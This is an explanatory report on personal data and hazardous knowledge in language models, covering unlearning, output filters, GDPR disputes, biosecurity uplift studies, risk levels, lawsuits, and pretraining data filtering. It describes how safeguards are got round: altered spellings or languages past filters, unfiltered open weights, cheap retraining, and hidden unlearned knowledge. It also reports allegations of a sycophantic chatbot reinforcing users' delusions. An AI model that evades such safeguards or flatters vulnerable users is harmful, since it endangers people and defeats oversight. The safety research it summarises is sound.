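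Google also tested samples from across the training text, most of which probably appeared only once or a few times, whereas Diwan and colleagues chose passages because they were repeated. But they counted the repeats in the Pile, and Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so nobody outside the company knows how often VaultGemma was trained on each passage.

Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for contact details and matched 2 of 200 answers to real people. They say these matches are not calibrated evidence of memorization. The details were public, and without the training data the researchers could not check whether the model had seen them.

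How well differential privacy protects someone depends largely on how many records contain their details. VaultGemma's guarantee strongly protects someone whose address appeared once on a forum, but gives much less protection to a plumber listed in fifty directories, because each page is a separate record. Similarly, Nils Lukas and colleagues found in 2023 that models they had trained with differential privacy for each sentence still leaked about 3% of personal details. Deduplication and differential privacy therefore work best together.

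### Removing one person's data from a trained model

If someone asks a developer to delete their data after a model has been trained, the surest method is to remove the data from the training set and retrain the model. Borkar and colleagues call this the current gold standard of unlearning. Pretraining is too slow and expensive to repeat for every request. A developer can collect requests and apply them to the next model, but the old one keeps the data in the meantime.

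Methods that change the finished model take less computation. The simplest reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make a chosen text less probable. In 2022, Joel Jang and colleagues reported that this could make a model forget particular passages with little loss of general ability, especially in larger models. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues tested several methods on models that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. None of the basic methods made a model behave as if it had never read about the authors it was meant to forget.

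Some unlearning methods only hide text, so a model can pass a test of forgetting while its parameters still hold most of what it was supposed to lose. In work presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues examined models that had unlearned news articles and books. Models treated with methods designed to preserve general ability still had, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. That rose to 83% after the researchers stored the parameters with fewer bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. Articles and books are much longer than an address, so the percentages may not apply to personal data.

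Unlearning also requires the developer to know what to remove. A name may belong to hundreds of people, and a model may reveal a fact in response to one question but not another. The person asking for deletion may have to supply the details they want to keep private.

### Refusals and filters

Most chatbots refuse some requests for private facts, such as someone's home address. Developers can also add an output filter, a separate program that checks each answer and blocks phone numbers or particular names.

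Output filters and refusal training both leave personal data in the model. A filter does not change the parameters, and refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. If a filter blocks "Anna Berg, 14 Mill Lane", the model may still give the address in another language or with the street name spelled differently. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that even a filter that caught every exact copy of training text let through slightly altered versions. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filter. Later training can also make private facts easier to retrieve without changing how often the model refuses, as Zhang and Mireshghallah found with DeepSeek-V3.1.

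Filters can also block too much. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off its answers whenever it was about to write certain names. At least one of those names belongs to many people, and OpenAI said a tool had flagged it by mistake.

Still, a filter has two advantages over removing personal data from the training data. It takes effect at once, and it works whether the model memorized a phone number, guessed it or found it on the web. For a chatbot that people can use only through a company's website, a filter may prevent most ordinary leaks.

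### Do the parameters contain personal data?

The difference between hiding a fact and removing it matters in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to see, correct and erase their personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's parameters contain such data, these rights may apply to the model itself.

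The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) argues that language models do not store personal data. A model breaks text into tokens, so the invented name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's parameters record how such fragments relate to each other, which on this view is information about language and not about Mia Müller. Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023.

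The paper adds that a correct answer may be a coincidence, and that extracting training data takes so much skill and effort that it may not count as a reasonable way to identify someone. A person's rights would therefore apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model itself. A company could also lawfully use a model that another company had trained unlawfully.

The argument about fragments is the weaker one. A database also stores a name as a series of common characters, and splitting the name up makes no difference if someone can get the characters back in the right order. Hamburg is right that nobody could reconstruct a whole training collection from a model, which has far too little capacity to store it, but a model can still have memorized a few million details.

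The EDPB took a different position in December 2024, after the Irish authority asked for its view. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it, so authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. For a model to be anonymous, the chance that someone could extract a person's data directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the chance that the data could appear in an answer, whether or not anyone was looking for it. This must hold for every person in the training data, and authorities must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

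This standard is demanding, because one extractable phone number could be enough to fail it. Differential privacy counts in a developer's favour. Output filters help only with the second condition, because they may not stop someone with direct access to the model. The EDPB also notes that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. VaultGemma, for example, passed Google's test and then completed 7.6% of the passages in a harder one.

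The law firm VISCHER (2024) disagreed with Hamburg but also thought it wrong to assume that data protection law always applies to a language model as such.

Courts have come closest to the question in copyright cases. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorized song lyrics. The judges compared the lyrics with the models' output and ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long and complex, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). They also held that a text can count as copied even if the model stores it as probabilities, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Days earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its parameters did not contain the copyrighted works. The two courts considered different models and different evidence of memorization,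 although The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents their rulings as contradictory.

The Munich reasoning would support the EDPB's view if courts applied it to personal data, but copyright law protects creative works and has its own definition of a copy. Other cases have left the question open. The law firm Freshfields (2025) reports that a Cologne court rejected a consumer group's argument that Meta broke the GDPR by using sensitive data for AI training. That case concerned the training, not what the parameters contain.

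The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon either. Its first case on generative AI concerns press publishers' rights, and in November 2026 an adviser recommended that the court reject the two questions about training as inadmissible. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

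### What correction and erasure can mean

If Hamburg is right, a company can satisfy a request for erasure by stopping its chatbot from giving out the information, and a filter may be enough. If the EDPB is right, whether the company has complied depends on whether someone could still extract the information from the model. The company might then have to use unlearning or retrain the model. It could not recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

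In extreme cases, a regulator can order the deletion of a whole model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says measures must be proportionate, which makes it hard to justify deleting a model with millions of users over a single phone number.

Correction is often harder than erasure, because the model has to stop giving the wrong answer and also give the right one. According to noyb's complaint about a public figure's incorrect date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the error and could block the date only by blocking everything else about the person. A chatbot that searches the web might find the right date, but the wrong one would remain in the model's parameters.

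Removing documents about a person might not stop a model from inventing false stories about them. In noyb's other complaint, the model's claim that a Norwegian man had murdered his children appeared in no document. Jansen (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, reports that Ireland's regulator is now handling the case. He argues that whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional.

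In October 2026, EU member states backed an amendment to the GDPR that would make it easier to use personal data for AI, but it is not yet law. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change "digital expropriation" and says that companies could use almost any personal data they hold without asking for consent. It also says that the text still refers to the existing right to object in specific cases. Even if the amendment passes, a developer who accepts someone's objection will have to work out how to remove that person's data from a trained model.

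## How much dangerous technical knowledge do models hold, and does it help people do harm?

Leading language models now answer difficult practical questions about virology better than most virologists. It is less certain whether this helps anyone do harm. In one large set of computer-based tests, novices with a model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But in the largest laboratory trial, models made no clear difference to how many people finished the work. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes.

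### Dual-use knowledge and uplift

Much dangerous technical knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. A vaccine researcher has to know how to grow a virus, and so does someone who wants to make a weapon from one. Textbooks and scientific papers contain most of this knowledge, so a model trained on them will have learned much of it.

A model that explains something from a textbook may add nothing to what a library already offers. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other sources available to them. They often express it as a ratio:

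uplift ratio = success rate with a model / success rate without one

The ratio of success rates with and without a model can mislead when success is rare. If one model raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 and another raises it from 20% to 80%, the ratio is 4 for both, but over 1,000 attempts the first adds 3 successes and the second adds 600. The danger also depends on how many people would try, which no trial can measure.

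### What knowledge tests measure

Nathaniel Li and colleagues released an early test of dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Publishing real weapons knowledge would have been hazardous, so the questions cover neighbouring topics that someone with that knowledge would probably also understand. GPT-4 answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and this high score left little room to tell later models apart.

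The Virology Capabilities Test followed in 2025. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, which people usually learn from colleagues rather than books. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. A related test covers human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

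*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model of early 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the virology test, even within their own specialities. The latest scores are higher. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the same test, against an expert baseline of 21.6% and roughly three percentage points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The new model also did slightly better on the pathogen test but worse on two other biology tests, so SecureBio saw no sudden jump in ability.

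The experts' score looks low partly because of how the test is marked. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged 78% of the statements correctly would score about 23% (0.78⁶), and someone who judged 92% correctly would score about 61%. The marking therefore turns a moderate difference in reliability into a very large difference in scores. It may still be reasonable for questions about laboratory work, where one wrong step can ruin an experiment.

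In the latest results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on an updated version of the test that is harder to pass with shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts explain little of its score. SecureBio tested a version without the usual biological filters, and the scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, so they measure what the model knows rather than what a member of the public could get from it.

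Scores for different models are not always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that 172 of the test's 279 questions require images, so a text-only model is tested on only the other 107.

Even a perfect test score would not show that a model can help someone with real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary work, which includes failed experiments and conflicting observations. A test question also states the problem, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

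### Trials of planning and problem-solving

Early trials found that language models gave people little extra help. In 2024, Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, asked small teams to plan a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Judges found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI ran a trial the same year with 50 biologists and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with access to GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

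The results changed with the models of 2025. In a trial by Anthropic, experts scored participants' written plans at an average of 25% when participants had only the internet and 63% when they also had Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues note that trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus.

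Zhang and colleagues ran a broader study with eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds each typically did one long programming task, with or without models. When models were allowed, participants could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The longest tasks had a limit of 13 hours.

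With models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models, so the comparison is better evidence of what a model adds than of what the novices had learned.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. This makes the fourfold uplift less surprising, because a person taking a written test can pass on the model's answer. Much of the uplift then reflects how well the model does on the test and how often the person trusts it. In a laboratory task, by contrast, the model cannot do the work for the person.

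The study had few participants, and they knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort. Some had tested models before. But these weaknesses would have to be severe to explain a fourfold difference. The study is also relevant to the argument that dangerous facts are public anyway, because both groups had the same internet access, yet those without models usually failed to find or understand the answers. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information from the models despite their safeguards.

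### A trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the same generation of models helps people do hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet.

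Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that serves as a tool in gene therapy. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Slightly fewer did so with models than without them.

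| Result | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Kept cells growing, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Kept cells growing, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |

The first row compares five people with four, so it is weak evidence. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

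The cell-growing task is more informative because many more people completed it. The difference among all participants could be due to chance (p = 0.059). It was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions, but excluding dropouts weakens random assignment's protection against bias. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner.

People in the model group tended to get further even when they did not finish a task. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, more people completed the step in the model group than in the other group. The exception was the final step of a DNA assembly task. In an analysis planned after the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a small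 benefit, but there may be none, and a fourfold benefit like the one in the computer-based study is unlikely.

The two studies used many of the same models, so better models do not explain the difference in results. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. Participants in both laboratory groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see how to handle equipment. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped them.

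The trial omitted some obstacles that a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. They also warn that the result does not estimate the worst case, since later models and more skilled users could achieve more.

### Why did so many novices fail?

If people failed because they lacked manual skill, better advice might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined this possibility for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' notebooks and conversations with models. They focused on the DNA assembly task. Its first step required no manual skill, only choosing the right materials from a list and a suitable method for combining them.

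Manual work may have been less of an obstacle than the original trial suggested. The trial recorded that 60 people in the model group requested materials, that 56 of them requested the right ones, and that only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded. But many people had requested several items, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method.

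That left 29 people whose attempt could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 41%. The people who chose wrongly would probably have had a lower rate, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, about half of those who tried the task failed before their manual skill mattered, often after a model had given them bad advice.

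This kind of obstacle can disappear as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. They base this prediction on the quality of the advice, but people do not always make good use of advice, as the 2025 participants' low opinion of the models suggests.

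### Is hands-on skill the main barrier?

The dispute over marginal risk (the danger that models add to what already exists) is largely about tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down. On one view, a model that repeats published facts changes little, because an attacker would still need this know-how and materials that are difficult to get. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued from the history of weapons programmes that even well-funded groups struggled because expertise was hard to transfer and organise.

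The opposing view is that models supply much of what such groups lacked, because they can put scattered information in order, suggest why an experiment failed and answer follow-up questions at any hour. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) separates the know-how into kinds that a model might affect differently: expert judgement that could be written down but rarely is, muscle memory, and knowledge that exists only in a team that works well together. Results on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest that models already have a good deal of the expert judgement, but muscle memory is harder to pass on in text.

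Jia and colleagues also argue that basic techniques are easier to learn than critics think. They estimate that a beginner can learn simple manual skills in days with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering living things. But most of those people had teachers and a working laboratory, and a degree takes years.

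The laboratory trial gives each side some support. Experts usually teach people in person how to keep cells growing, yet more than half of the novices with only the internet for guidance managed it, far more than the organisers had expected. But about 94% of all participants did not complete the central tasks, even with a laboratory provided.

Evidence that laboratory skills are easy to learn doesn't necessarily strengthen the case against models. If novices can learn these skills from videos and websites, the overall danger is greater than people assumed, but less of it is due to models. Models matter most for steps that public sources explain badly, where a good answer would determine whether someone succeeds. In the trial, choosing the right materials was such a step.

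Both sides have mostly argued about novices, but trained biologists already have the manual skills. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The company described five cases. No law required it to act, as the physician Céline Gounder observes (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). The cases show that people with relevant training bring such work to chatbots, but not how much the answers helped. Nor do they show that anyone was building a weapon, since legitimate research on dangerous pathogens can look much the same.

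The trials also provide little evidence about access to materials. All the participants in the laboratory trial worked from a supplied inventory, so their results cannot show whether they could have obtained the materials themselves or whether a model would have helped.

### How developers turn results into risk levels

Large developers sort their models into levels of risk and add protections as the level rises. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model is High if it could meaningfully help people with basic training create a known threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without a person.

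OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol as High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI rates both as Critical for cybersecurity, where a model can do much of the work itself because the work happens on a computer.

A model can receive a High rating without a trial having shown it to be dangerous. Developers have mostly treated a low score on knowledge and planning tests as ruling out serious uplift, and a high score as inconclusive. When Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Its small planning trial contributed to the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 for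 the same reason. Google said that year that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning threshold for help with such weapons.

This approach is cautious, but it becomes less informative as models improve. Once every leading model scores far above the experts, a knowledge test can no longer rule out danger or distinguish a somewhat worrying model from a very worrying one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) therefore has separate groups of tests for the High and Critical levels. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers its life-science model, also lists tests that go beyond recall, including troubleshooting and predicting how proteins function.

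Some newer tests try to measure whether a model could contribute to new research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot have memorized them. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms a model can carry out alone. OpenAI calls these tests exploratory, and 21 results are too few to set a threshold.

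Developers choose their own levels and tests, so one company's High rating may not match another's. Outside testing provides a partial check. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That was enough time to test the model's knowledge, but not to run anything like an eight-week laboratory trial. Results from such trials come out long after the models they study. Those for the mid-2025 models appeared in February 2026, and the analysis of what had gone wrong appeared in November.

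### Lawsuits over harm to users

Dangerous answers can also hurt the person who asks for them, and this harm has led to far more legal action than answers about weapons have. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, especially to parents. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

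*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and delusions, and promoting, assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that it helped users plan attacks, including mass shootings, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. These allegations come from the states' complaints and are not court findings.

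OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more safeguards, but acknowledged that no system can be perfect. It mentioned its parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections for teenagers.

Only some of this harm comes from dangerous knowledge stored in the model. Wrong medical advice is false information, which falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, and a delusion can grow without any technical facts. The states put much of the blame on the chatbot's manner. They say OpenAI made it agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that it then reinforced their beliefs. A search engine might return the same fact about a drug, but it would not present itself as a friend or adapt its answer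 to a person in distress.

That difference changes what uplift means. For weapons, researchers compare what a person can do with and without a model. For a suicidal teenager, they would need to know what would have happened without the conversation, which is very hard to establish for one person. The states may not have to establish it in the same way. *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the states' cases rest on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, and that the core allegation concerns how OpenAI marketed its products. A court could therefore decide whether the company misled the public without determining how often its chatbot causes harm.

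### When a model finds something new

Models can now produce hazardous knowledge that was in none of their training text, whereas arguments about uplift usually assume that the knowledge already exists somewhere. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep data private, which its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other affected only a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic published both attacks because neither affected any system in use.

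Anthropic treated later findings differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but were not an immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

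The argument that the facts are public anyway does not apply to such a finding, because someone who wanted to exploit the weaknesses could not look them up. Nor would a lack of laboratory skill slow them down. A person with the method might still need considerable computing power or expertise, but outsiders cannot judge this while the details remain secret. The public also has to trust the companies' claim that the threat is not immediate.

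Other researchers can learn from even a careful announcement that weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, which is close to what Bostrom called an idea hazard. The statement also names a set of newer standards, called post-quantum cryptography, that the findings do not affect, and this narrows the search for weaknesses. The companies had a reason to disclose this anyway, because people will not replace their cryptography unless they know they need to. Post-quantum cryptography rests on different mathematics, and both companies plan to move their own systems to it by the middle of 2027.

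Secrecy may not last long, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months and others with similar models could presumably do the same. The joint statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and it defends testing models for such abilities by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

The cryptographer Matthew Green made a related argument in July, before the later findings became public. He said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world is already choosing replacements for its older methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the replacements survive attacks by AI, people will have better reason to trust them. Green acknowledged that this depends on some hard problems surviving. It also depends on organisations replacing the old methods before someone else finds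 the weaknesses. Replacement may still come too late for encrypted messages that an adversary has already copied and stored.

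## Can dangerous knowledge be left out, removed or restricted?

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training text, try to remove the knowledge after training, or leave it in the model and control who can reach it. In experiments with small models, filtering greatly reduced the target knowledge and did little other damage. But anyone who has the parameters and suitable text can train the knowledge back in, sometimes for less than $100 of computing. Screening programs and vetted access are easier to adjust, but they work only while a company keeps its model's parameters private.

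### How a filter works

To filter training data, a developer first decides what counts as hazardous and collects examples of hazardous and harmless documents. The developer uses these examples to train a classifier, a program that scores how likely a document is to be hazardous. The classifier scores every document in the training data, and the developer discards those above a chosen threshold and trains the language model on the rest. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones.

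Harmless documents vastly outnumber hazardous ones, so even a filter with a low error rate can discard many harmless documents. In a hypothetical collection of a billion documents, 0.1%, or one million, are hazardous. A filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It leaves 50,000 hazardous documents and discards about 20 million harmless ones, so fewer than one in twenty of the discarded documents are hazardous.

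The developer could run a slower, more careful classifier on the flagged documents only. Suppose it confirms 95% of the hazardous ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones.

| Filter (invented example) | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents discarded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| First classifier only | 50,000 | 19,980,000 |
| Both classifiers | 97,500 | 1,998,000 |

The extra check saves about 18 million harmless documents but lets another 47,500 hazardous ones through. The harmless documents discarded by a filter for biological weapons would mostly be about ordinary biology and medicine, so the model could lose useful knowledge in those fields.

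The model may not learn much from the 50,000 hazardous documents that remain. They make up only about one in 20,000 documents, compared with one in 1,000 before filtering, and models usually store a fact only after training on it repeatedly. But the classifier's mistakes matter more if it misses a particularly clear manual.

### Models that never read the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included more instructional and specialist text. One model trained on the unfiltered data, while for the others the researchers removed documents about dual-use biology.

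The filter first checked each document against a list of key terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the target topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks. This step took little compute and cleared more than 90% of the collection. A small classifier then judged the remaining documents by their meaning.

In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every document the word list had caught, without running the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in the final part. A looser version used the classifier in the final part and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

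O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had failed to learn using the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that covers topics close to weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which a model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

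The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of other school and university subjects, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. The researchers acknowledge that removing so much text may have had effects that standard tests miss.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics. The safeguards that the researchers had added after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect obtaining good text to be harder, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce and cover only fairly harmless topics.

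Filtered models could still use a document supplied to them. The researchers created 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore regain some of the knowledge that filtering removed.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model probably adds little in such cases, because a person could find the same document with the same search tool. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the novices in Zhang, Knight and colleagues' trial usually failed to find or understand the answers using only the internet.

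The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite documents on the target topics with errors. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the target questions, possibly because the models still learned enough about the subject from the false documents to guess better.

All these results come from fairly small, text-only models without instruction tuning. The tests measured factual knowledge, so they do not show how much filtering would reduce a model's ability to help with practical work.

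### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that judges whole documents can miss a few hazardous sentences in an otherwise harmless one. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in the English web pages it was trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. In the version that worked best, they replaced each flagged token with a placeholder and trained the model on the rest of the document.

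The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve what the models learned about biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much a filtered model had lost by calculating how little computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the original amount with token filtering and 1/30 with document filtering, so token filtering caused the greater loss.

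Both kinds of filtering affected larger models more. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in subjects unrelated to medicine. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology.

The results depended heavily on the classifier. The best one still disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford added even a few random errors. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold, but this also weakens the model's other abilities.

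Rathi and Radford tested whether a model needs some dangerous knowledge to recognise and refuse dangerous requests by training their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The researchers think this is because the model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. Document filtering worked less well, since that model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

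Filtering may not work as well on the largest models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. The largest language models in these two studies had 6.9 billion parameters, while some current open-weight models have nearly 3 trillion.

### The price of restoring a lost ability

Developers of specialised biology models also filter their data. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without proteins from viruses.

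Filtering again had a greater effect on larger models. As the unfiltered models grew, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins but 99% as much on non-viral ones. The 36% figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval: 13% to 60%), and the researchers trained each model only once.

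The researchers then trained the filtered models on the sequences they had left out, which restored nearly all of the lost ability. The largest model cost the most to retrain. It needed 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, costing $47 to $79, to match the unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences. The smallest models had recovered by the first check.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. Their estimate assumes that someone already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, whereas experts would have to write or select much of the text needed to restore dangerous knowledge to a chatbot. Controlling access to hazardous data may therefore protect against retraining better than filtering alone.

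Retraining took more resources for larger protein models, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. But the evidence conflicts on how fast resistance to retraining grows with model size. In the protein study, larger models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover. Rathi and Radford found the opposite in language models.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

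AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to hacking from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a very large open-weight model that Moonshot announced in October 2026.

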